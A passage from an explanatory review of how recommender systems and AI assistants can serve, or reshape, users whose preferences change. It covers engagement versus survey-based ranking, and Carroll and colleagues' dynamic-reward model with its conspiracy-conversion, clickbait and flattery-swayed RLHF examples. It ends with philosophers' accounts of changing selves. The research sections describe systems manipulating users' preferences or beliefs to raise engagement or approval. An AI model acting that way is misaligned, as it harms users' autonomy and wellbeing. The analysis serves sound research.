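Overall, people liked the engagement-ranked tweets only very slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. They liked the engagement-ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side. Readers also reported feeling slightly happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

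Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The simulated feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Giving people what they say they want could therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so it may not show what a platform could do with all the tweets available to it. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

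### Training a live feed on survey answers

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, published in January 2026) describes a field experiment by engineers at the Chinese company Kuaishou, who changed the ranking on a live short-video platform. Their system asks some viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" once they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Viewers can choose satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain.

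The survey appears on about 0.5 per cent of video views, and fewer than 2 per cent of viewers who see it respond, so there is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. These answers would have almost no influence if engineers simply mixed them with the clicks and watch times. Li and colleagues instead train a separate part of the model on the answers alone. They then take pairs of videos with different answers and adjust the main ranking to favour the one with the better answer.

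In a seven-day test of the system in two parts of the platform, satisfied answers rose by 0.9 per cent in one and 0.5 per cent in the other, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 per cent. Watch time also rose by about half a per cent in each, so in this case the company didn't have to choose between satisfaction and engagement.

Seven days is too short to tell whether the gains are a sign of sustained value to users, as Li and colleagues take them to be. They based their survey question on Kahneman's work on experienced utility and designed it to capture the immediate experience of a video, so at best it measures momentary wellbeing. They also checked the survey's validity by showing that satisfied viewers engaged more than usual with the videos. This suggests that people weren't answering carelessly, but it can't show that the survey detects when people engage with something they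 regret.

Surveys have other weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues report that people often give quite different answers when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others, and that on five-point scales respondents rarely give anything but a 4 or a 5. One platform's predictions of survey answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. A feed that relies on such predictions is using a rough proxy, even if the survey question is good.

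People also game the report and block buttons to push posts down other users' feeds. Surveys are harder to game because a platform can send them to a random sample. But the company still chooses the question, and participants in the workshop noted that it can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a change it already wanted to make.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a way to use surveys that needs far fewer answers. A platform could check whether satisfaction rises or falls as visits get longer, and rely less on engagement where satisfaction falls. It could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the example above, the gap between the two videos the user wanted and the five they watched is a direct measure of how moreish the platform's content is.

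### Why retention is still a proxy

Companies that want a longer view usually measure *retention*, which is whether people keep coming back, for example by counting daily users months later. This has advantages over counting clicks, because people who click on clickbait today may eventually tire of a site full of it. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years, and the filters on clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts had the largest effects.

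People also return to things they regret. In the table above, raising moreishness from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts the benefit of a visit from 3 to 1, yet the user still comes back because 1 is better than nothing. Visits would get longer and the platform would lose no users. If alternatives vary between users, some will leave, and Kleinberg and colleagues recommend watching for this. But those who remain may have the strongest habits rather than the most to gain. Before the Facebook experiment, its participants would have counted as satisfied users on a retention metric.

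Measuring retention over a longer period doesn't fix this, because a strong habit can last for years. It may make matters worse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that a recommender trained on total engagement over time can raise that total by changing its users.

Replacing retention with a direct measure of wellbeing is difficult. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as life satisfaction by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change meant to promote meaningful social interaction, and found no difference in general wellbeing between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. An average effect near zero gives engineers very little to optimise, and it can hide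 larger effects on a few people, such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed fills with diet videos.

### Platform practice in 2026

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) brought together 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities for *Evaluating for the Long Term*. The standard problem they describe is using about seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits to predict how a change in ranking will affect the number of daily users six months later. Most platforms extrapolate from short experiments because they run thousands a year and can't wait six months for each one.

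Participants largely agreed that a change which looks good in the short run is seldom bad in the long run. In 95 per cent of 200 Netflix experiments, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months. Exceptions are more common with changes to content quality, as in YouTube's tabloid test. In another exception, Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, and time spent fell at first but was higher a year later. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, largely because long experiments are expensive. Because of the expense, companies also tend to run them only for their most significant changes, which may not be typical.

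The short-run and long-run measures that agree here are both business outcomes. Their agreement suggests that a week of data is often enough to predict whether people will still be using a service months later, but it doesn't show that they will be better off for using it.

Predictions of this kind also fail once engineers optimise for the measure they are based on. One participant gave the example of a platform that finds that users active on day seven tend to be active on day 60, and so sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as well as it did. The workshop's main recommendation was to run at least a few long experiments, and at least seven platforms have run some lasting three months or more.

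Surveys about individual posts are now an established part of ranking. Five of the seven platforms at the earlier workshop already used them, alongside engagement predictions and quality scores. Companies use surveys about people's overall experience mainly to evaluate changes after making them. Cunningham and colleagues found little public information about companies using these surveys to choose what a feed shows.

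## A recommender that can change what its user wants

A recommender with a long horizon can gain engagement by changing its users' tastes, because some tastes are easier to serve than others. There may be more videos that suit them, or people who have them may click more readily. If training happens to find a sequence of videos that moves people towards such tastes, it will reinforce that sequence, even though no engineer intended it.

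The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an early warning in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a recommender can change what its user wants. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) treats this as part of a wider problem. It considers a recommender that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The engineers want it to learn more about its users, but it could also improve its score by changing who those users are or what they like. The paper calls an incentive *hidden* if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and warns that a change in the training method can lead the system to act on it.

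In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences shift with what they see. A recommender trained with a long horizon drove everyone's preferences towards one point, and a short-horizon recommender did the same to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

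The researchers used the random recommender to approximate how users would change "naturally". They then calculated how much less engaging each recommender's choices would have been if its users had changed that way instead. On this measure the long-horizon recommender did 35 per cent worse than the short-horizon one, which did 40 per cent worse than one trained with a penalty for shifting preferences. These percentages depend on the simulated users and the choice of baseline, so they don't show the size of the effect in real life. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind real recommenders have.

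### Letting the reward function change

Engineers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a reward function R. A *policy*, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over the horizon H. The reward function stays the same throughout.

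In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues let it change. They define a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* as

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩,

where Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in. Each state θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) now gives the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person scores an action, including mood and beliefs, so a change in θ is not always a preference change in the strict sense.

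Each reward function can score every step, including those at which the person is in a different state. Someone who is calm today can say what she would want done if she were furious tomorrow. If one policy comes out best by all the reward functions she could reach, the designer can simply use it. Otherwise the process is *normatively ambiguous*, which means that no single policy maximises

E[R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R_θ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)]

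for every θ in Θ. The designer then has to decide whose scores to use, for instance when someone asks an assistant to refuse her unhealthy food and later orders a burger.

An engineer who treats θ as one more part of the state, with a single reward function covering everything, still has to make this decision. Carroll and colleagues prove that a conversion to an ordinary decision process is always possible once somebody has decided how to score each possible course of events, but choosing those scores is the same decision.

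### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose feed can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing for a step, he goes back to his old self. He scores the two actions differently in each state:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
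| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

*Real-time reward* adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, based on his preferences at that step. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one, for a total of 100H − 200 over H steps. Doing nothing scores 10H. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, 20 to 0. Over three, showing conspiracy theories scores higher, 100 to 30, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement come close to using this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

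The original Bob would score each of those steps −100. The total includes his objection only once, because by the second step he has changed and no longer objects.

Giving Bob a much lower first score, as a defender of real-time reward might suggest if conversion is so bad, would only delay the result. Even at −1,000, conversion wins from the thirteenth step. The original Bob could object more strongly as the horizon grows, but the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest would never end. Their reply works for scores that people report. If the scores instead measured how well Bob's life was going, neither version of him could choose them, and a hedonist might accept the conversion.

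Maximising real-time reward can even override a preference that never changes. In another of their examples, the original person gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the influenced person gives 25 and 20. Both versions prefer to be left alone, but the highest total comes from influencing the person at every step except the last, because the influenced person gives higher scores to everything. This policy makes sense only if a 20 from one version of a person represents more wellbeing than a 5 from another.

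*Initial reward* scores every step by the reward function the person had at the start. This is roughly what happens when engineers learn what someone wants and then train a system against that fixed record. If Bob starts as his original self, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him the theories, and if he lost interest, it would convert him again. This is *lock-in*, where the system holds a person to the preferences they had when it learned them. A therapy chatbot might likewise learn the preferences of a client who approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns, and keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have begun to question them. Updating the record periodically may not help, since a converted Bob will say he wants to stay as he is.

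*Final reward* scores every step by the reward function the person has at the end. People often understand their choices better in hindsight, which is a good reason to ask them afterwards. But final reward ignores the original Bob's objection. Even with a single step, converting Bob scores 100, because he judges the conversion after it has happened, while doing nothing scores 10, so the system can persuade him by any method that works. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF, since raters judge a reply only after reading it, when flattery may already have swayed them.

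### Derek, the reluctant poet

Under initial reward, a system gains nothing from a person's later approval, but it can still have an incentive to change that person, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

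The best policy under Derek's initial reward function is to get him writing and never stop encouraging him. He then scores his life at −10 per step. The assistant has changed what he wants as a side effect of giving him what he first wanted, and it keeps serving an ambition he no longer has. The objective doesn't count his later scores, so nothing in it limits how miserable he can become.

Using his final reward function doesn't protect him either, because the best policy in that case encourages him until the last step and then stops. Presumably he then drifts back to being an ambitious man who isn't writing, and he looks back on his years of poetry with approval.

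Philosophers disagree about whether a person's earlier or later self has authority. Bob's case might suggest that a system should listen to the earlier self, and Derek's case the later one, but neither rule gives an acceptable answer in both cases.

### How the horizon affects influence

Researchers had given conflicting advice about a system's horizon, which is how far ahead it plans. Some recommended *myopic* systems, which consider only the current step, so that they would have nothing to gain from changing people. Others found cases where myopic systems influence people anyway, or where a longer horizon removes the incentive to influence them. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

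First, training on longer episodes makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes twenty steps, a system that trains on ten-step episodes will never learn how to do it.

It also gives the gains from influence more time to accumulate. Bob's conversion takes only one step, but the gains don't make up for the initial loss until the third.

Finally, a recommender that plans further ahead can account for harm that a myopic one misses. In their clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user gives an honest headline 5 units of engagement and clickbait 8, while a disillusioned user gives either one 1. A myopic system picks clickbait. A system that plans two headlines ahead compares 8 + 1 = 9 for clickbait first with 5 + 8 = 13 for clickbait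 second, so it starts with an honest headline. If it makes a new two-headline plan after every headline, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows any.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a horizon long enough to reveal the harm of clickbait may also be long enough for a system to learn to form addictive habits in its users. Shortening the horizon to prevent addiction could then bring the clickbait back.

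No simple rule gives a safe horizon. In one example that Carroll and colleagues constructed, leaving a person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9 at the third and one point less at each step after that. Influence has the higher total only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another contrived case, influence is best at every odd horizon and at no even one.

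They also prove a theorem about long horizons. It covers a finite process without chance events, in which the person has two possible reward functions and can never return to the first after moving to the second. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run. If

r̄(after influence) − r̄(best policy without influence) > ε

for some positive ε, then at any sufficiently long horizon every optimal policy influences the person.

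In the proof, the system takes a fixed number of steps, k, to reach the point of influence. Any loss in those steps affects the average less as the horizon h grows. The total advantage of influence eventually exceeds εh, so no policy that leaves the person alone can be the best.

The theorem shows that a large initial objection gives no lasting protection under real-time reward, because in the end all that matters is whether the changed person gives higher scores per step. The theorem does not establish that such influence is harmful, since a good piano teacher also turns a reluctant pupil into one who enjoys playing. It also does not show that training will find the best policy. Carroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether real recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies.

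A recommender that looks myopic, because it makes one choice at a time, may still optimise for the long term. Around 2016, YouTube picked each video by predicting how long the viewer's whole session would last, which depends on everything that happens after that choice. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining such a system on data from its own recommendations, and its predictions become accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system trained on the long horizon from the start. This retraining is one way to reveal the hidden incentive that Krueger and colleagues warned about. Real platforms filter and reorder recommendations and their audiences keep changing, so it isn't known how far this happens in practice.

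### Eight objectives compared

Because no horizon is safe in general, Carroll and colleagues look for an objective that takes changing preferences into account, and they compare eight candidates. In the table, R(t; θ) is the score that the person in state θ gives to step t. The sums run over all H steps, and training maximises their expected value.

| Objective | Formula | Reason for it | Failure |
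|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Converts Bob if the horizon is three steps or more |
| Final reward | Σ R(t; θ_H) | People judge better in hindsight | Ignores earlier objections, so any persuasion that works is worthwhile |
| Initial reward | Σ R(t; θ₀) | Later approval earns nothing, so there should be no incentive to seek it | Locks in a converted Bob and makes Derek miserable |
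| Natural-shifts reward | Σ R(t; θ), averaged over the states θ the person might have been in at step t without the system | People can change at their own pace | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ), using only policies under which θ changes just as it would without the system | Rules out influence completely | Rules out good influence too, and may leave little the system can do |
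| Myopic reward | R(t; θₜ) for the current step only | A system that ignores the future can't gain by changing it | Shows clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(t; θ*), where θ* is a state the designer trusts | Uses the person's best judgement | Somebody must choose θ*, and serving it can still change the person, as with Derek |
| ParetoUD | No sum; the policy must pass two tests | No version of the person should think the system worse than nothing | Often permits only inaction |

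Natural-shifts reward resembles the measure in the 2022 simulation. It avoids locking people into their current preferences if those would have changed anyway. But Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so the reward is still based on his ambition.

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both Bob and Derek alone and avoid clickbait. Both choose inaction in all three cases, if showing ordinary news counts as inaction. A system that never acts would do equally well, so these cases don't show that either objective could produce a useful assistant.

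### Influence that every version of a person would accept

Carroll and colleagues don't want to rule out all influence, because a tutor or a therapy chatbot that changes nothing is useless. They propose allowing influence that is *unambiguously desirable*. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total that policy π earns when reward function θ scores every step. A policy passes the test if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could reach.

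Doing nothing always passes the first test, so ParetoUD combines that test with a second, *Pareto efficiency*. Among the policies that pass the first test, the system must choose one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

One example is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Whichever career Taylor chose, Taylor would be glad to have chosen it. Every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. An assistant may therefore encourage either career, though the tests don't determine which.

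Bob's case is more typical of hard choices. If any version of Bob objects, the system can't act. The original Bob gives doing nothing the highest possible score, so he would veto any policy that ever showed him a conspiracy theory, however much the converted Bob would enjoy it.

The veto also becomes more restrictive as systems become more persuasive, because the test covers every state that some policy could produce, including states nobody would want to be in. If a system could turn its user into a fanatic, that fanatic gets a veto over what the system does for the user today, even if the system never uses that ability.

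Unanimous approval doesn't guarantee a good result either. In another example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant can get him to drink two by making him worried enough about dehydration to aim for three. ParetoUD recommends this, and Carroll and colleagues rate the result as hard to assess. Charlie's score falls from −1 to −5 because he is now anxious and still missing his target. The test misses the harm from the anxiety because each version of Charlie compares the two policies from within a single state of mind. A worried Charlie would rather drink two units than one, but the test doesn't cover whether he would rather not be worried.

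### The missing baseline

Both ParetoUD and the definition of influence depend on knowing what would have happened without the system. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences someone if their reward function changes differently, or with different probabilities, than it would have if the system had done nothing. Doing nothing is easy to define for a reminder app, but a video feed has to show something, and a random, chronological or most-popular feed would each affect users differently. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

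Changing the baseline can change the result. If Taylor would have become a cook without any help, encouraging teaching would no longer be unambiguously desirable, because the cook would object. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and advise designers to be especially careful about influence where inaction is hard to define. That advice is reasonable, but inaction is hard to define for nearly every recommender.

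### Invented scores and missing information

Carroll and colleagues also invented the scores in their examples, choosing values they thought people in each state might plausibly report. One coherent example is enough to show that an objective can fail, even with invented numbers, but any estimate of how often it fails depends heavily on the scores. If the converted Bob gave conspiracy theories a 5 instead of 100, for example, a recommender optimising real-time reward would not convert the original Bob at any horizon.

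A more serious difficulty is that the same numbers can describe quite different situations. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, so any formula that uses only the scores and the transitions must treat them alike. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone because of something the model leaves out, such as that conspiracy theories are usually false or that Diana may have bought the trainer to get her off the couch.

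Carroll and colleagues accept that the problem arises partly because the designers' description left out this information, but they doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant for a system that covers as many subjects as a social media feed. Their model also gives Diana no direct way to express a meta-preference, such as wanting to become someone who enjoys exercise, because its reward functions score actions and not the change from one reward function to another.

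The model doesn't separate changes in preference from changes in belief. If Bob's values haven't changed but he has come to believe something false, a designer could score the feed by what he would want if his beliefs were correct. Carroll and colleagues think it is reasonable to treat beliefs separately, but they don't expect the two kinds of change to be easy to tell apart.

Some apparent changes in preference may come from a person learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models someone whose reward function is fixed but unknown to them. They try things and gradually choose better, while an AI system watches and tries to infer the reward function. Someone who dislikes their first opera and loves their tenth might fit this model or the dynamic-reward one. Under the fixed-reward model, their later choices are better evidence of what they wanted all along,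 but if the AI system changed their taste, those choices partly reflect its influence.

### Limits on influence instead of an optimum

Carroll and colleagues suspect that there is no objectively best way to serve a person whose preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. Similarly, countries hold elections even though no voting system satisfies every reasonable requirement.

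The comparison with human helpers is only partly encouraging. A friend who gives bad advice usually influences a few people and can see how they react, while a recommender may serve millions. Training also favours whatever raises the recommender's score, including methods no friend would think of. Designers who settle for acceptable behaviour still have to specify it in a form that a machine can follow.

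Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable. They criticise ParetoUD because it would probably often recommend inaction. They propose a system that would still try to improve an estimate of the person's wellbeing, but only within limits on how it may change them.

One limit is an influence budget. Let Δₜ be the distance at step t between the person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy. The budget requires

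Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step,

so B limits the total influence and δ stops it from happening too quickly. Designers would choose the baseline to suit the setting. For an educational system, they might compare it with a human tutor instead of with no teaching at all. As written, the formula compares average preferences, so a system that was equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes might appear to have no influence.

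Another limit is that the person should not be too dissatisfied when they look back at the end. On its own, this would have the same weakness as final reward, since the converted Bob would be delighted. A third limit rules out a system that is expected to make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences.

The limit on false beliefs could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. A budget alone would treat them the same if their preferences moved the same distance, but conspiracy theories would usually make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise might not affect Diana's. The limit could do this because it uses information that Carroll and colleagues' model doesn't represent separately. The limit wouldn't help with Derek, who may have no false beliefs about poetry and stops liking it once he is a poet.

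Kanwal and Tran concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing preferences already reflect harm, such as an addiction. A tight budget would then preserve the addiction. They have not tested their proposal on people, and they leave open the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the choice of baseline. Whoever sets these will decide how much a system may change someone, and in which direction.

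## Choosing between two lives when each would be preferred once lived

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes an academic who must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden. He will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. An AI careers adviser built to satisfy his preferences could therefore recommend either, and a few years later he would agree with it. His approval would be no better evidence that the advice was good than that of the newcomer, who could have grown used to either going out or staying in.

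In the reverse case, a woman deciding whether to marry will wish she had chosen differently whatever she does. If she marries, she will develop perfectionist ideas about marriage that her own doesn't meet, and if she stays single, her standards will be less exacting and she will wish she had married. An adviser who aimed to match her later preferences would fail whichever option they recommended.

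An adviser told to satisfy someone's preferences needs that person to have one ranking of the options. Here the ranking depends on which life the person chooses, so more facts about the two lives wouldn't solve the adviser's problem.

### Letting each self judge its own life

Bykvist represents such cases with a grid. The numbers below are from one of his examples and fit the career choice. A positive number means the person favours a life as a whole, a negative number means he dislikes it, and zero means he is indifferent.

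| | His view of life in Oxford | His view of life in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| If he lives in Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| If he lives in Sweden | 6 | 8 |

A desire theorist might accept two principles about such a grid. One is that a life is good for a person exactly when they would favour it while living it. The other is that if a person would prefer life A to life B whichever of the two they lived, then A is better for them.

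Bykvist shows that these principles can contradict each other. Suppose a woman would score A at 0 and B at −2 if she lived A, and would score A at 8 and B at 6 if she lived B. She would prefer A in either case, so A should be better for her. But she would be indifferent to A while living it (a score of 0) and would favour B while living it (a score of 6). That makes B good for her and A not good, so A can't be the better life.

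He gives up the principle about preferences, which also produces a cycle when there are three lives. Suppose she would rank them C, A, B while living A; A, B, C while living B; and B, C, A while living C. The principle then implies that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, although her ranking within each life is consistent.

On Bykvist's own view, each possible self's preferences count only for the life that self leads. The Oxford philosopher would score his life at 0 and the Swedish fiddler would score his at 8, so Sweden is better. The marriage case also depends on how the woman would feel about each life while living it, even though she would envy the alternative.

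This requires comparing the strength of attitudes between two possible versions of one person. Bykvist replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. Even without exact strengths, a life the person would favour is better than one they would dislike. But an AI system would usually have to rely on ratings, and the same rating may not mean the same thing in both lives, as with the newcomer's two 8s.

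The view is more troubling when somebody can manufacture the attitudes. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an essay that adapts a case from the philosopher Richard Arneson, describes a pill for a happily married man who loves his friends, his work and mountain biking. The pill would make him abandon all of these and spend his days contentedly reading about science. By stipulation, his lifetime wellbeing would rise, and he would have no false beliefs. If each life is judged only by the attitudes within it, he should take the pill.

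According to the essay, the pill would be worse for him if he prefers to keep his attachments. Nobody will ever hold the attitudes that favour the pill unless he takes it, so refusing it frustrates no one. This is a good reason not to give an AI system credit for desires it has created. However, it doesn't help the academic much, because either move will create new desires. If those don't count, he can go only by the desires he has before he moves. Bykvist says his theory does not yet cover the creation of new desires, and he assumes the attitudes in his grid are already rational and autonomous.

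### Counting only present preferences

A simpler rule is to use the preferences a person has when they ask for advice. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, defends a theory of this kind about what people have reason to do. On the *self-interest theory*, combined with a desire theory of wellbeing, people have most reason to do whatever best fulfils the desires they have over their whole lives. On the simplest *present-aim theory*, they have most reason to do whatever best fulfils their present desires.

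Parfit objects that under the self-interest theory, people may care more about themselves than about strangers, yet may not give extra weight to what they want now. He argues that if reasons can depend on who is acting, they can also depend on when. He came to favour a critical version of the present-aim theory, which sets aside irrational desires. People who follow it need not live for the moment, since they may now care equally about every part of their future.

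Present preferences are a poor guide to future tastes. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) recalls telling his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother asked why he would want to, since he would then be eating something he hated. The joke works because he would enjoy broccoli by then. A defender of present preferences can reply that the brother now wants to enjoy his meals, whatever is in them.

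That reply is less convincing when someone's values change. Pettigrew's character Fernando can bind himself today to give a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows that by the time he retires he will want the money to go to his children. The younger and older Fernando don't obviously share a deeper aim, like enjoying dinner. Counting only his present preferences lets the younger Fernando decide and ignores what the older one will want done with his own pension.

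A machine that follows the same rule has the initial-reward objective, which kept Derek writing poetry he hated. The rule also doesn't settle the choice if the academic is torn between Oxford and Sweden when he asks.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew treats a person as something like a company whose chief executive changes over the years. The present self makes the decision, but on behalf of all the others. If Uᵢ(a) is the value that self i gives to the life resulting from option a, the value of the option is a weighted average,

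U(a) = α₁U₁(a) + α₂U₂(a) + … + αₙUₙ(a),

where the weights α add up to 1. If the result is uncertain, the present self uses its own beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

His main example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. At present she would find police work frustrating because it leaves so little room for self-direction. But people's values tend to shift to fit their jobs, and as a police officer she would come to value conformity more. With invented scores, suppose she now gives police work 2 and conservation 6. As a police officer she would give police work 7, and as a conservation officer she would still give conservation 6. If her present self has weight w, and her later self has the rest, police work is worth

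2w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 5w,

and conservation is worth 6. She should join the police only if w is below 0.2.

Bykvist's comparison would favour the police by 7 to 6 if those numbers measured her attitudes to each life as a whole. Pettigrew thinks that a rule that always favours the better-satisfied future self gives too little weight to what she values now. He asks what it would mean to value something if one would happily exchange that value for one that was easier to satisfy. But giving the present self all the weight would trap people in the values they happen to have.

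The method also explains what is wrong with choosing something because "I'll be glad I did it". Deborah, another of Pettigrew's characters, has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She will love whichever child she has and be glad to have had that child rather than another. Her later selves would therefore value the two outcomes equally, so her present preference for waiting determines what she should choose.

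Pettigrew also lets each self value the whole life, not only its own moment. Chinara badly wants to have written a novel, but will stop caring about it once she has finished. If each self could score only what it had at the time, writing it would never be worthwhile, because she would never have the finished book while she wanted it. Pettigrew thinks she may still reasonably write it. An AI system that added up nightly satisfaction scores would advise her against it.

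The weak point of this approach is how the weights are set. Pettigrew suggests basing them on how closely two selves are connected, through shared memories and beliefs, shared values, or sacrifices that one made for the other. A past self who gave up a great deal may therefore be owed some consideration. But in a 2021 article for the blog Open for Debate, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he accepts that these duties leave "a lot of wiggle room". A person can use that room to decide for themselves, whereas in an AI system a developer would set w, and in Aneri's case raising it from 0.15 to 0.25 would change her career.

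Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that adding up the preferences of separate time-slices ignores the practical unity that makes someone a person and not merely a series of conscious moments.

### What an informed person would want

Perhaps the academic's two later selves would agree if they knew more. Bykvist thinks this is true of some people. A bachelor may want to marry only if he would still want to be married afterwards, so telling him that he wouldn't is enough to change his mind. Other wants rest on ideals that have no such condition. Someone who thinks marriage sacred may want to be married even if he will stop valuing it, just as an honest person can want to stay honest even if they stop caring about honesty. Two possible versions of one person, like two people with different ideals, can therefore still disagree when both are fully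 informed.

A theorist could guarantee agreement by defining ideal preferences as those of someone who knows what is truly worthwhile and wants only that. Bykvist points out that the preferences are then redundant, because what is truly worthwhile already settles the question.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution. They doubt that this approach helps when someone's values drift or when someone deliberately takes up a new way of life, because the later values are no better informed than the earlier ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) recommends finding out why a judgement changed before deciding whether an AI system should follow it. A change that comes from careful thought deserves more weight than one that comes from ignoring half the information.

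Anderson and colleagues idealise a narrower set of preferences, those about how AI should behave. They want AI to meet a minimum standard based on what people would want from it on reflection, such as accuracy rather than flattery. People who disagree about how to live might well agree on that standard. An accurate adviser would at least tell the academic that he will probably approve of either choice, but it still couldn't determine which to recommend.

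Some of the relevant information may also be impossible to get in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches people something they could learn in no other way and changes their core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time. According to Paul, someone who has never had a child can't know what being a parent would be like for them, so they can't give it a value to compare with the alternative. Bykvist (2015), reviewing Paul's book *Transformative Experience*, explains that Paul thinks such a choice can be rational only if the person values the discovery itself, whether the experience turns out to be good or bad.

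Some philosophers argue that parents can tell others enough about what parenthood is like for them to make a reasonable choice. An AI system could go further and use the experiences of thousands of parents to predict how satisfied a similar person would be. The prediction might be accurate, but it would describe how the person would rate their life after parenthood had changed them, and they would still need a reason to defer to that rating when deciding.

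Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, doubts that cases like Paul's raise any special difficulty for ordinary theories of rational choice. She is more interested in choices where the choosing itself, rather than a later experience, changes who a person is. If the academic becomes a fiddler partly by committing himself to it, an adviser that treats the decision as a matter of predicting which life he will prefer leaves out the effect of his commitment.

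### Goods that do not depend on preference

An objective list theorist can ignore these rankings and ask which life has more of what is worth having. That could settle a choice between a life with friends and one without. It is less useful for comparing philosophy with music, which may be equally worthwhile. Some philosophers use a person's preferences to break such ties, but the academic's preferences can't break this one because they depend on which life he chooses.

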